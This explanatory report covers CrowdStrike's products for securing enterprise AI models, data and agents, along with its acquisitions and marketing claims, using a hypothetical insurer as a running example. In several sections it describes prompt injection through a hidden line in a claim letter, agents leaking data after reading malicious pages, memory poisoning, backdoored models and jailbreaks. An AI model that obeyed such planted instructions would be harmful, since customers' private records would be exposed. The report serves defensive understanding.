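# CrowdStrike products for securing enterprise AI models, data and agents

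## CrowdStrike's place in the AI security market

CrowdStrike is a US cybersecurity company best known for software that detects and helps stop attacks on computers. Since 2024 it has also sold products and services that protect the AI models its customers run, the data those models use, and the programs that act on the models' output. Its rivals in this market include Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Microsoft, along with start-ups that the bigger companies have been buying.

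Suppose an insurance company uses AI in several ways. Its claims handlers summarise letters with chatbots. Its developers have built an assistant that answers policyholders' questions from the company's files. Its programmers run coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision.

The chatbots are the simplest case. Whatever a claims handler types or pastes in is a prompt, the text that a person or program sends to an AI model. If the prompt includes a customer's medical report, the report goes to the company that runs the chatbot. Some handlers will also use tools that nobody at the insurer has approved or even knows about, which security staff call shadow AI. In March 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) counted more than 1,800 different AI applications on its customers' devices, in nearly 160 million separate instances. The count does not distinguish approved tools from unapproved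 ones, but few security teams can have reviewed that many applications.

The policyholders' assistant has more parts to protect. The insurer rents a model from a cloud provider, connects it to a store of claims files and gives it an account with permission to read them. Without breaking into any of these, an attacker can use prompt injection, for example by sending in a claim letter with a line of hidden text that tells the model to list other customers' claims. The model may comply, because models cannot reliably separate their owner's instructions from the text they read. Simpler mistakes matter too, such as a claims store left open to the internet. AI security posture management (AI-SPM) looks for such mistakes by continuously listing an organisation's AI services and models in the cloud and checking them for unsafe settings and known flaws. AI red teaming means attacking an AI system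 with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

The coding agents can do the most damage. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending data, to reach a goal. The insurer's agents run on its programmers' laptops, which are endpoints, the industry's term for computers that people or programs work on, including servers. Many agents reach outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. They also tend to use the programmer's own accounts, so the harm they can do is limited by what those accounts allow. An agent that reads a web page containing malicious instructions may leak a project if that is all it can open, but may leak or delete far more if it has administrator rights. CrowdStrike pointed out in March that such actions often look the same as a legitimate user's,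 which makes them hard to detect with software designed to catch intruders.

### The Falcon platform and its AI products

CrowdStrike sells its software as one platform, Falcon. The customer installs a single program, the Falcon sensor, on each endpoint, where it records each application's commands, scripts, file activity and network connections and can block them. CrowdStrike's cloud service analyses the records for signs of attack. Software that detects attacks on endpoints and helps stop them in this way is called endpoint detection and response (EDR). CrowdStrike also sells add-on modules, including some for identities, cloud systems and SaaS, which is software that customers use over the internet (CrowdStrike, 2026). Another module, Falcon Next-Gen SIEM (security information and event management), is a searchable store of security records from many sources. Under a contract called Falcon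 Flex, a customer commits to spending once and can add modules later without negotiating again. An insurer that already has the sensor on its laptops can therefore add much of the AI protection for them by subscription. Where it has no sensor, it has to rely on other CrowdStrike products.

CrowdStrike also uses AI to do security work, and its marketing often doesn't distinguish this from protecting customers' AI. In August 2025 CrowdStrike (2025) announced one service of each kind on the same day. AI Systems Security Assessment examines the customer's AI systems, while AI for SecOps Readiness helps the customer's security team use AI. SafeMind, a set of CrowdStrike models for attack and defence, is also meant for security work rather than for protecting customers' chatbots or agents. The same is true of Agentic Adversary Emulation, in which a SafeMind model looks for routes through a customer's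 network to its key assets. The two kinds of work overlap somewhat, however. Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves at Fal.Con 2026 Europe*, reports that the staff of Dreadnode, a start-up that tests customers' AI systems, will join the CrowdStrike laboratory behind SafeMind.

CrowdStrike put together its products for protecting AI in a little over two years:

- September 2024: AI-SPM
- November 2024: AI Red Team Services
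- September 2025: agreement to buy Pangea
- December 2025: Falcon AIDR on general sale
- March 2026: endpoint release
- September 2026: Falcon Guardian
- November 2026: AI Kill Switch; agreements to buy Dreadnode and Fiddler AI

Some of these dates are when CrowdStrike announced a product, not when customers could first buy it. In September 2024 CrowdStrike (2024) "unveiled" AI-SPM but used the words "general availability" only for a companion module that tracks sensitive data. CrowdStrike (2024) did launch the red-team service that November. The March 2026 announcement lists eight features and ends with a warning that some may be unreleased, but does not identify which.

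AI detection and response (AIDR) is CrowdStrike's name for products that monitor AI use in real time and act on threats. The first, Falcon AIDR, grew out of Pangea, whose software inspects prompts. Its successor, Falcon Guardian, adds controls over which agents may run. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, told Villamil (2026), in *AI detection and response emerges as a security category*, that the company thought of AIDR "not so much as a product" but as a category, so the label can cover parts at different stages of development. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) reports that two parts of Guardian were not shipping at its launch on 1 September. These were a managed service, due later that quarter, and an AI gateway, a server through which an organisation routes its traffic to AI models so that it can log, filter or block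 it. The gateway was in pre-beta, and CrowdStrike promised general availability in the following fiscal quarter, from November 2026 to January 2027. The company also expected to complete its purchases of Dreadnode and Fiddler AI by the end of that January.

### What each seller starts from

Most companies that sell AI security started in an older line of business, which still shapes what their products can observe and stop.

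CrowdStrike and SentinelOne started with endpoint security. A sensor on the programmer's laptop records what the coding agent does there, including actions that never touch the network, such as deleting a folder. The sensor records nothing when an agent runs entirely on a supplier's servers or when a contractor works on their own laptop. CrowdStrike has been filling these gaps with separate features for cloud and SaaS agents, and it bought Seraphic, a browser security company. In November 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) combined the sensor's monitoring with inspection of network traffic on the endpoint and with hooks, which are points inside an agent program where other software can inspect a step and allow or block it.

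Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Check Point came to AI security from network security. Zscaler's service sits between users or agents and the applications they connect to, and checks each connection against the customer's rules. It can cover a device with no Falcon sensor if the traffic passes through the service, but it doesn't cover what an agent does on the device itself. *5 Things To Know On CrowdStrike's 'Watershed' Zscaler Acquisition Deal* (Alspach, 2026) reports an example from George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, in which an agent pulls sensitive data from a laptop and sends it to an unauthorised model. Falcon would detect the activity on the device, and Zscaler would track where the data went. Cisco announced AI Defense in January 2025, and Palo Alto Networks announced Prisma AIRS that April. Both products test AI applications and filter their traffic.

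Wiz began in cloud security. It scans a customer's cloud accounts for unsafe settings, and in November 2023 it extended the scan to AI services. Google agreed in March 2025 to buy Wiz for $32 billion. A product of this kind would find the insurer's open claims store, but would not by itself stop a claims handler from pasting a medical report into a chatbot.

Microsoft sells protection at several of these points and is strongest in identity, because so many organisations already manage staff accounts with its software. Entra Agent ID, which it announced in May 2025, gives an agent its own identity, so an administrator can see and withdraw the agent's permissions without changing the programmer's. Palo Alto Networks also moved towards identity security in July 2025, when it agreed to pay about $25 billion for CyberArk, which specialises in protecting accounts with high-level access.

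The remaining sellers began with the AI model itself, by testing it or filtering its inputs and outputs. Most were start-ups, and larger companies have bought many of them. CrowdStrike entered the market the same way, by acquiring Pangea. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike to Acquire Pangea to Launch AI Detection and Response (AIDR)* (2025) notes that Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera, another AI security firm, on the same day as the Pangea deal. Cisco had already agreed to buy Robust Intelligence in August 2024. Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Protect AI in April 2025, and SentinelOne agreed to buy Prompt Security that August. Zscaler bought SPLX, which does AI red teaming, in November 2025.

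The prices suggest how much the buyers valued a quick start. Pangea, founded in 2021, had raised roughly $51 million, and SecurityWeek puts its reported sale price at about $260 million. Alspach cites *The Wall Street Journal*'s figures for the November 2026 deals, which are about $400 million for Fiddler AI, which records and explains what agents do, and $95 million for Dreadnode. CrowdStrike disclosed neither price.

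CrowdStrike made a much larger move on 23 November 2026, when it agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares. The two companies had long been partners, with more than 2,000 shared customers and 16 links between their products, according to CrowdStrike. The purchase seems inconsistent with what CrowdStrike had told customers. In March it said that network controls were not designed to govern what agents do, and at Guardian's launch it argued that the device was the only place with a complete view of an agent's actions. *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion* (Otto, 2026) quotes Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, reconciling the two positions: the network "really starts on the endpoint", but "where the agent travels needs to be governed and controlled as well". This is more modest than CrowdStrike's position in March,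 and more believable. An endpoint sensor can record in detail what happens on its own machine, but not all of the insurer's agents and data are on machines the insurer controls.

CrowdStrike's purchase of Zscaler needs approval from regulators and Zscaler's shareholders, and Alspach reports that it is expected to close between August 2027 and January 2028. Until then, Zscaler remains a separate company with its own AI security products. The purchase would also increase CrowdStrike's competition with Palo Alto Networks, which already sells network security. A year earlier, Constellation Research's *CrowdStrike reports strong Q3, 22% revenue growth* had described the two companies as competing to persuade large organisations to consolidate their security on one platform.

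### Claims to be first, only or leading

Whether CrowdStrike's claims to be first are true mostly depends on how narrowly one reads them. CrowdStrike's *Innovations in Falcon Cloud Security at Fal.Con 2024* (2024) presents Falcon Cloud Security as the industry's first CNAPP (a bundle of tools for protecting cloud systems) to unify posture management for infrastructure, applications, data and AI with the detection of live attacks. Wiz had announced AI security posture management (AI-SPM) ten months earlier, and Microsoft had put its own version into preview in May 2024, so CrowdStrike could claim to be first only with the combination. At the time, it had not yet announced general availability for the AI component.

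CrowdStrike was not early to inspect live AI use either. Falcon AIDR went on general sale in December 2025, eleven months after Cisco announced AI Defense and eight months after Palo Alto Networks announced Prisma AIRS. Pangea was also selling prompt filters before CrowdStrike bought it.

CrowdStrike's third claim, which SiliconANGLE reported at Guardian's launch, is that competing AI security tools come without their own SIEM, so customers must pay for another company's, at a cost that rises as they run more agents. This is a fair criticism of start-ups that sell only a prompt filter, but it is misleading about the larger rivals, since Microsoft sells Sentinel, Cisco owns Splunk, and Palo Alto Networks and Google each have a comparable product. CrowdStrike may mean only that Guardian's price includes storage of the agent records, which would be an advantage for some buyers, but only in price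 and packaging.

In a March 2026 release, CrowdStrike also called itself "the market's leading AI security platform". The release includes no sales figure, market share or test result to support the claim. Its only numbers are counts of AI applications on customers' devices, which measure how much AI those customers use.

### Sales and forecasts

CrowdStrike has published one dollar figure that bears directly on whether it leads the market. On 23 November 2026, with the results for the quarter that ended on 31 October, Kurtz said that Falcon Guardian had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of active subscriptions) since the quarter's end. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian hits $100M ARR in its first year* (2026) quotes the statement, which gives no number of customers. CrowdStrike's total annual recurring revenue at the end of October was $6.26 billion,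 according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's filing. Guardian therefore accounts for about 1.6 per cent of the total.

That is still fast for a new product, though how fast depends on the starting date. Guardian had been on sale under that name for less than three months, so the figure very probably includes subscriptions that CrowdStrike first sold as Falcon AIDR. The August results are little help in tracing the growth. Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike Is 'Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer' For AI Era*, reports Kurtz as saying that growth in Falcon AIDR's recurring revenue "nearly tripled" from one quarter to the next. It is unclear whether he meant the revenue or only its rate of growth, and Alspach gives no starting amount.

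In December, CFi.CN's *CRWD云安全ARR破10亿 AI升级驱动增长新周期* (2026), a Chinese financial report, reported that Falcon Cloud Security had passed $1 billion in recurring revenue, about 16 per cent of the company's total. The product includes AI-SPM, but it also protects ordinary cloud systems. The report does not separate the revenue from the two, so the $1 billion can't all be counted as AI security revenue.

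CrowdStrike estimates that buying Zscaler will add more than $185 billion to its total addressable market in 2029 (the most that all possible customers might spend on the kinds of product it would then sell). The company used this estimate in its public case for the deal. The figure covers all kinds of network security, so it doesn't indicate how much customers will spend on protecting AI.

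## Checking AI systems before use

The insurer can check the assistant it builds for policyholders more closely than the chatbots and coding agents it buys, because its own developers choose the assistant's model, write the software around it and set its permissions. CrowdStrike's cloud protection product, Falcon Cloud Security, scans settings, software and stored data for known problems. CrowdStrike also sells tests in which its consultants attack the assistant to find weaknesses that a scan would miss.

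### Scanning cloud accounts

AI-SPM, the part of Falcon Cloud Security that covers AI services, needs no software on the machines that run them. The security industry calls this "agentless", where "agent" means software installed on a machine, not an AI agent. Typically, the customer gives the scanner permission to read its cloud account, and the scanner retrieves a list of services and their settings from the cloud provider. This suits rented models because they run on the provider's machines, where the customer can't install a Falcon sensor.

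*Secure AI across your cloud estate*, CrowdStrike's web page for AI-SPM, lists four services that the product covers. OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock sell access to ready-made models, while Amazon SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI also let customers train and run their own. The page doesn't make clear whether "OpenAI" includes the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud, so an Azure customer would need to ask CrowdStrike.

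AI-SPM records which AI services and models an account contains, which applications use them and what data they can read. It flags unsafe settings and risky access. It also checks infrastructure as code, the text files many companies use to build their cloud systems automatically, so a developer can correct an unsafe setting before the service exists.

Each finding is shown with a dated history of changes, which helps administrators establish when the problem began, who is responsible and whether a fix has worked. Large companies often have more findings than their staff can deal with, so they need to decide which to address first. In March 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced a way of ranking cloud weaknesses by how likely attackers are to exploit them, given current attack methods.

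Suppose a developer at the insurer sets up the assistant's model service for a demonstration. He opens it to any internet address without a login so that colleagues can try it from home, and gives it an account that can read the whole claims store because that is quicker than choosing folders. He then forgets to reverse either setting. AI-SPM lists the new service and flags both settings. Each might be defensible alone, since many services are open to the internet and the assistant has to read some claims, but together they let a stranger ask the model for customers' records. Falcon Cloud Security can show such a combination as an attack path, a chain of weaknesses leading to something valuable, with automatically generated steps for fixing it.

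The administrator closes the service to outside addresses, limits its account to the folders it needs and scans again to confirm both changes. She also corrects any template the developer used to build the service, so that later copies don't have the same fault. The settings don't show whether anyone used the opening, so she still has to find that out. Falcon Cloud Security lets her search Amazon's and Microsoft's activity logs from its console, but the logs will help only if the insurer had already switched on logging for the claims store.

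A scan records the settings at one moment, and the developer could reopen the service an hour later. CrowdStrike says that its inventory of cloud systems updates in real time, which would shorten the delay in detecting such a change. A model can still be unsafe when its settings are correct, because an assistant with the right permissions may obey an instruction hidden in a claim letter.

CrowdStrike's product page gives no figure for how many unsafe AI settings AI-SPM finds or misses, and it cites no independent test. A security executive at Wex, a payments company, is quoted praising AI-SPM for protecting AI work from the first line of code onwards, but he gives no results. The page's most prominent number, a 264 per cent return on investment, comes from a Forrester study of Falcon Cloud Security as a whole. CrowdStrike paid for that study, according to a footnote in its *Stop cloud breaches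 from build to runtime*. The same page reports 100 per cent detection and no false positives in a 2025 evaluation by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. That is better evidence, but it concerns attacks on cloud systems, not AI-SPM's checks.

### Finding sensitive data that AI can reach

An administrator who knows that the assistant can open a folder also needs to know what the folder contains. Data security posture management (DSPM) finds and classifies an organisation's sensitive data and shows how people and programs can get to it. The version that CrowdStrike put on general sale in September 2024 scanned Amazon's S3 storage service for health records, personal details and payment card data, and added the results to the inventory of cloud systems. At the insurer, it might find real medical reports in a folder that developers had labelled as test documents.

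Such a mistake matters more when an AI model can read the folder, because the model may repeat anything in the documents it has read, while an ordinary program displays only the fields its programmer chose. The administrator can move the reports or withdraw the assistant's access before launch.

In its 2024 description of the scan, CrowdStrike names only Amazon's storage, but it has since widened its data products. In April 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) announced a dashboard for AI systems in the cloud that also tracks sensitive training data. In March 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Data Security, which finds and classifies data on endpoints and in browsers, SaaS, cloud systems and AI workflows. It is also meant to prevent data leaks, such as those caused by employee mistakes.

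### Finding AI services that nobody approved

The insurer's security staff can order checks only on systems they know about. A developer with a company cloud account can start a model service in minutes, or connect an approved application to an outside tool through MCP, without telling anyone. In March 2026, CrowdStrike announced Shadow AI Discovery for Cloud, which is meant to find unapproved AI services and connections to models and MCP tools that nobody manages. It is unclear from the announcement whether the product was already on sale.

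CrowdStrike's consultants also look for unapproved AI through a service called Shadow AI Visibility. In a post republished by SecuritySenses, CrowdStrike says its consultants have never met an organisation with an accurate list of its AI tools and services. One customer had counted 150 agents, but the consultants found more than 500. Another had not approved any agent development but had more than 70 agents running. CrowdStrike doesn't name either customer or explain what it counted as an agent. Organisations that already suspect a problem may also be more likely to pay for such a search. The examples make it plausible that official lists are often badly incomplete, but they don't show how incomplete a typical list is.

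### Checking software packages and model files

Developers build much of an AI application from packages, which are ready-made pieces of software downloaded from public collections. They bundle the application and its packages into a container image, a file from which a cloud system can start identical copies of the application. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Cloud Security Identifies AI-Driven Packages in Container Images* warns that attackers put malicious AI packages into these images, sometimes without the security team's knowledge. Falcon Cloud Security lists the AI packages in each image, traces which other packages they rely on and flags those with known flaws.

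A list of known flaws is little help against a package that an attacker has only just corrupted. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that a group linked to North Korea put a malicious package into 131 trusted frameworks from Mastra, which makes software that developers use to build AI applications. It also reports that another group compromised more than 300 packages in a single day.

On 2 September 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) introduced a feature to protect against such attacks by blocking malicious packages on endpoints before their code can run. In November it extended the protection to the cloud, in a release that *Watch the Fal.Con Europe keynotes* (2026) lists as "New Falcon Cloud Security Innovations Secure the Cloud AI Runs On". Falcon Cloud Security now compares the packages in a container image with CrowdStrike's intelligence about compromised software, while developers build the image and while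 it is stored. If it finds a match, it can stop Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, from starting the image. CrowdStrike describes all this in the present tense but gives no date of general availability. The check works only once CrowdStrike has identified a package as malicious, so it may come too late for an attack's first victims.

The model file needs its own check. Some file formats can include program code that runs when an application loads the file, so a model from a public website can contain malware like any other download. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by tampering with the model's training, so that it behaves normally until a particular word or image triggers a different response. In April 2025 CrowdStrike announced AI Model Scanning, which looks for both problems in models that run in containers and can block a suspect model. The feature was probably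 in service by that August, when CrowdStrike listed it among the tools its consultants were using.

Malware in a model file is a familiar problem, because a scanner can examine the code. A backdoor is much harder to find, because it consists of small differences among the millions or billions of numbers that make up the model. CrowdStrike does not explain in its announcement how the scanner recognises a backdoor, or give a detection rate for either problem. A clean scan is therefore some evidence against malware and much weaker evidence against a backdoor.

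### How CrowdStrike checks Charlotte AI

CrowdStrike says it has used Falcon ASPM (application security posture management) on Charlotte AI, its own AI assistant that helps security analysts investigate attacks. Falcon ASPM, another part of Falcon Cloud Security, maps the components of a running application and the connections between them. Charlotte AI consists of several agents, which use different models and have permission to do different tasks.

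CrowdStrike's *How Falcon ASPM Secures GenAI Applications and Lessons from Dogfooding* describes three uses of Falcon ASPM. The tool alerts staff when Charlotte AI calls a service for the first time, opens a new database connection or links to another company's software, and staff confirm whether the change was intentional. It also inventories the software inside Charlotte AI and monitors how each piece behaves, so that staff can concentrate on flaws an attacker could reach. Finally, it maps which components call which others and how often, so an unexpected service would stand out.

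CrowdStrike then matches these features to six threats from a list by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance. One is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that an agent stores and later relies on. To detect this, CrowdStrike watches for unexpected data flows and new database connections. That would catch some attacks, but planting the information through a connection that Charlotte AI already used might cause no visible change. CrowdStrike says its use of the tool demonstrates "effectiveness at enterprise scale", yet it reports no attacks caught, flaws found or false alarms. The case usefully describes how a team might work with the tool, but it does not show how well the tool works.

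### Attacking the system with permission

Somebody has to test the policyholders' assistant to learn whether it will obey a hidden instruction. CrowdStrike's AI Red Team Services, on sale since November 2024, provide people to do this. They test language models together with any plug-ins, data sources and other components the customer has connected. They look for weaknesses such as exposure of sensitive data, unsafe settings, and flaws that would let an attacker run unauthorised code or manipulate the application.

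CrowdStrike's data sheet divides the work into three parts. The first is a penetration test, in which consultants check the application against OWASP's ten main risks for language models, such as prompt injection, and examine each point where the model connects to something else. They then report the weaknesses and how to fix them. In the second, an adversarial emulation exercise, the consultants imitate real attackers in a scenario designed for the customer's systems and recommend ways to prevent leaks and unauthorised access. The third tests the customer's staff as well as its software. One CrowdStrike team attacks while another helps the customer's security team detect the attack and respond, using Charlotte AI in the investigation.

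The insurer would probably want the penetration test before launch, while it can still change the design. The third exercise makes more sense once the insurer's security team is monitoring the assistant. The data sheet gives no price, duration or minimum number of tests, so a buyer would have to settle these in the contract. According to MSSP Alert's *CrowdStrike Expands Agentic AI Security Tools in AWS Marketplace*, customers can also buy the service through Amazon's online software shop.

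CrowdStrike announced its AI Systems Security Assessment in August 2025. The assessment first uses Falcon to find the AI in the customer's SaaS, cloud systems and endpoints, including agents with high-level access, whereas the red team needs a system to attack. CrowdStrike then tests models and systems with its own benchmarking tools and advises on governance and design. The assessment suits a company that doesn't yet know which of its AI systems most need attention. CrowdStrike calls the benchmarking tools "internal", so customers may find it hard to compare their results with another tester's.

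CrowdStrike's launch announcements and data sheet for these services include no customer names and no count of weaknesses found. Published counts would help buyers judge the testers' skill, but even a skilled team can't prove a system safe. A clean report means the testers found nothing with the methods they tried in the time they had. The same prompt can also produce different answers, and the model's supplier may update it soon after the test.

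### What Dreadnode would add

Automated tests are cheaper to repeat after each such change. Dreadnode, which CrowdStrike has agreed to buy, sells a platform for running them. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) reports that the platform tries more than 100 known attack methods on models and agents, ranks the problems it finds by severity, and relates them to OWASP's list and to the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The platform also tests the MCP servers through which agents reach their tools, according to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026). CrowdStrike plans to build the technology into Falcon Guardian, which would use the results to recommend improvements.

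The insurer could run the same tests every time its developers changed the assistant's model, instructions or data. Automated tests would not replace the consultants, because a hundred known methods may still miss a weakness specific to one company's claims process that a person who had studied the process might notice. The number of methods also does not show how often each succeeds, or how many real weaknesses the platform misses.

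CrowdStrike expects to complete its purchase of Dreadnode by the end of January. News reports up to early December 2026 give no sign that it had done so, and its conference page still described Dreadnode as a company it was going to acquire. Customers may also want to ask what will happen to their test results. Kurtz told the conference that what Dreadnode's platform learns "will make SafeMind's model even stronger", but Alspach, who reported the remark, does not say whether the lessons would come from customers' own systems.

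## Inspecting prompts and protecting data

Tests before launch can't reveal what the insurer's staff will later paste into a chatbot or what a claimant will hide in a letter, so CrowdStrike also sells filters that read prompts and responses while people and programs use AI models. The filters grew out of Pangea, a start-up CrowdStrike agreed to buy in September 2025.

### From Pangea to Falcon Guardian

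Pangea made filters that developers could add to their own AI applications. It put two of them on general sale in February 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Pangea expands AI security offerings with AI Guard and Prompt Guard*, 2025). AI Guard looked for sensitive data, malicious links and unwanted content such as violence. Prompt Guard looked for prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. According to Pangea, Prompt Guard combined heuristics (rules of thumb) with classifiers (programs that learn from examples how to sort text). CrowdStrike was already one of three companies that supplied AI Guard with threat intelligence for checking files and internet addresses.

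When CrowdStrike (2025) announced the purchase, it planned to use the filters for both the chatbots employees use and the applications customers build. The resulting product, Falcon AIDR, went on sale three months later. CrowdStrike said that AIDR drew on research into more than 180 known prompt injection techniques, logged how employees and agents used AI, and blocked passwords and regulated data before they reached a model. CrowdStrike (2026) kept these functions when it replaced AIDR with Falcon Guardian.

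### A prompt containing customer records

AIDR for Endpoint, which CrowdStrike announced in March 2026, inspects prompts in desktop programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. For example, if a claims handler pastes forty claims into the ChatGPT program on her laptop to summarise them, including names, bank details and diagnoses, the product is meant to read her prompt before it reaches OpenAI.

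The filter first identifies the kinds of data in the prompt. Pangea's AI Guard recognised more than 50 types of personal and confidential information. Software can easily find a payment card number, which has a standard length and a check digit, but a diagnosis is harder to find because people describe illness in ordinary words. LiteLLM's *Pangea*, a guide to using the filter with another company's gateway software, explains that customers could add their own patterns, so the insurer might add the format of its policy numbers.

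The filter then applies the customer's policy, which Pangea called a "recipe". When CrowdStrike announced the purchase, it said Pangea's policies let a company block public models while allowing safe internal use. The insurer could therefore forbid bank details in public chatbots but permit them in the assistant it runs for policyholders.

The policy also determines what happens to the prompt. The insurer could let it through and log it, or block it. AI Guard could also redact the prompt, in this case removing the names and bank details and sending the rest. It could also encrypt a number while keeping its format, which prevents errors in databases that expect, say, eight digits. Redaction probably suits the claims handler best, because she still gets her summary and has less reason to try again on her own phone, where the insurer can't inspect anything.

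Pangea offered all these actions before CrowdStrike bought it, but it is less clear which of them work everywhere in Guardian. CrowdStrike mentioned only blocking when it began selling AIDR. In June 2026, Maxim AI, a CrowdStrike partner, said its gateway could use AIDR to rewrite risky responses as well as block them.

Logging also creates a privacy risk. A log that keeps the handler's whole prompt contains another copy of forty customers' medical details. Logs may also contain questions employees have asked a chatbot about their own health or their managers. Before switching on full logging, the insurer needs to decide who may read the logs and how long to keep them.

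### Controls on files and data flows

The handler might instead export the claims to a spreadsheet, delete a few columns and upload the file. CrowdStrike has a separate product for this, Falcon Data Protection for Endpoint. CrowdStrike's *Secure AI at Machine Speed* describes a matching technique that recognises sensitive content even after someone has modified or repackaged it for an AI tool. CrowdStrike doesn't say how much a file can change before the technique stops recognising it.

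An administrator can write rules based on the type of content, its source or its sensitivity label. A rule based on source could stop the spreadsheet because it came from the claims system, even if the handler had deleted every column that a content rule would recognise. The rules apply to AI tools whether or not the insurer manages them.

In the policyholders' assistant, data passes between programs in the cloud without anyone pasting it in. Falcon Data Protection for Cloud monitors such transfers with eBPF, a Linux feature that lets monitoring software run inside the core of the operating system. The product looks for unauthorised transfers to outside destinations, including AI services. CrowdStrike labelled it a beta, or trial version, in the same article.

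AI Data Flow Discovery for Cloud, part of CrowdStrike's March 2026 release, is meant to show sensitive data moving into and through AI services as it happens. For example, a developer might change an AI assistant so that it sends the model a customer's whole file, including medical records, instead of one page. A scan of stored data would show only that the assistant can read the file. AI Data Flow Discovery should show the medical records going to the model, and it can start an automatic response. CrowdStrike did not make clear whether the product was already on sale.

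### A letter with hidden instructions

A claimant sends the insurer a letter with a hidden line that tells the model to list other customers' claims. The assistant's software extracts the letter's text, including the hidden line, and a filter can check it immediately. When a staff member or policyholder later asks about the claim, the software combines the letter, the question and the insurer's instructions into one prompt, which a filter can check again. SecurityWeek reports that AI Guard examined data from outside sources as well as prompts and responses.

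If both checks miss the hidden line, the model may request access to other customers' files. CrowdStrike said that Pangea's software could prevent such risky requests. If the model does get the files, its answer will contain names and diagnoses, so the filter for sensitive data may block it even though the filter for prompt injection missed the attack.

The hidden line is harder to recognise than a card number because claim letters contain many legitimate requests, such as to pay a different bank account or disregard an earlier letter. A filter can't block every sentence that gives an instruction, so it has to estimate how likely each one is to be an attack.

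CrowdStrike's announcements don't explain how Guardian makes that decision. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, which documents a different filter, gives an example. A user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the assistant calls a weather service. The filter scores the call 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more confidence that the call doesn't fit the user's request. The score is below the threshold of 0.7, so the filter allows the call. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests.

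### Where inspection takes place

A filter can act only on the prompts that pass through it, and employees use many AI programs. CrowdStrike counts more than 1,800 AI applications in nearly 160 million instances but does not define "instance", and its footnote refers only to the company's results for the quarter that ended in January 2026. Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon update makes the endpoint the hub for AI security* takes the word to mean customer installations, which is the natural reading. A laptop with three AI programs would then count three times, so the figure is not a number of people or devices.

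By comparison, CrowdStrike names eight desktop programs whose prompts AIDR for Endpoint can inspect. They include some of the most popular, so they may account for a large share of use. For the rest, the insurer can use CrowdStrike's discovery feature, a cruder option that the analyst firm NAND Research reports can allow, monitor or block individual AI applications on an endpoint.

Many employees use chatbots through a web browser. CrowdStrike's browser protection, which came from its purchase of Seraphic, works inside the browsers people already have. CrowdStrike (2026) listed it as available in November. A command-line coding agent runs outside the browser, so the insurer needs another control for it.

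Endpoint network inspection covers more programs, because it examines AI traffic entering and leaving the computer, whichever program sends or receives it. It misses models that run entirely on the computer, since they produce no network traffic. Most AI services also encrypt their traffic, and CrowdStrike does not explain on its product page how the inspection reads it. The insurer should test it with the programs its staff use.

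Hooks avoid the encryption problem because they let Guardian check a step inside the agent program, just before the agent sends a prompt or uses a tool. CrowdStrike supports hooks in five coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode and Cursor. It described support for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, as "coming soon". Hooks protect only supported agents, so they don't cover any that the insurer's programmers write themselves.

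None of these controls covers the policyholders' assistant, which runs in the cloud. AIDR for Cloud, also announced in March, inspects prompts from applications that run in containers and use OpenAI's format for requests to models. Many other suppliers accept that format, but CrowdStrike's description doesn't cover applications that use a different one. The product's release status is unclear, because CrowdStrike's page for Guardian still marks the extension of AIDR to cloud workloads and Kubernetes as "coming soon". A separate feature covers agents that customers build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

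### The AI gateway

An AI gateway can filter prompts from computers that have no Falcon sensor, such as a contractor's laptop, if the insurer's models accept requests only from the gateway. SiliconANGLE reports that CrowdStrike designed its gateway to apply the customer's policy to every call, including calls to tools through MCP.

CrowdStrike's gateway was still in pre-beta when Guardian launched on 1 September 2026, but by 3 November it was on general sale and came with Guardian at no extra charge, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). Because it went from pre-beta to general sale in only two months, early customers may want to test it thoroughly before they route all their AI traffic through it. If the gateway fails, every application that depends on it may stop working. CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, which cuts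 agents off from their models, also works through the gateway.

Customers who already have another company's gateway can connect CrowdStrike's filters to it. In June CrowdStrike (2026) announced links to gateways from eight companies, including Databricks, Google, Kong, LiteLLM and Microsoft. The Google gateway was Apigee, which manages traffic between applications. In September CrowdStrike (2026) added a link to Google's Agent Gateway, for AI applications built on Google Cloud. Neither announcement gives a general availability date for the Google links.

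CrowdStrike's own gateway can also use Falcon's data on the user, the agent and the device. The insurer might let a programmer send source code to an approved model from an up-to-date laptop, but block the same request from a laptop with known security flaws. The gateway can't inspect requests that bypass it, or actions such as deleting a local folder. The head of JetStream Security, one of the eight gateway partners, said in the June announcement that gateways alone give only "surface-level visibility".

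### The 99 per cent claim

CrowdStrike claims that Guardian detects 99 per cent of prompt attacks in under 100 milliseconds, according to NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian*. NAND Research notes that independent security teams have not yet tested the claim using real attacks. It also discloses that its clients may include companies it writes about.

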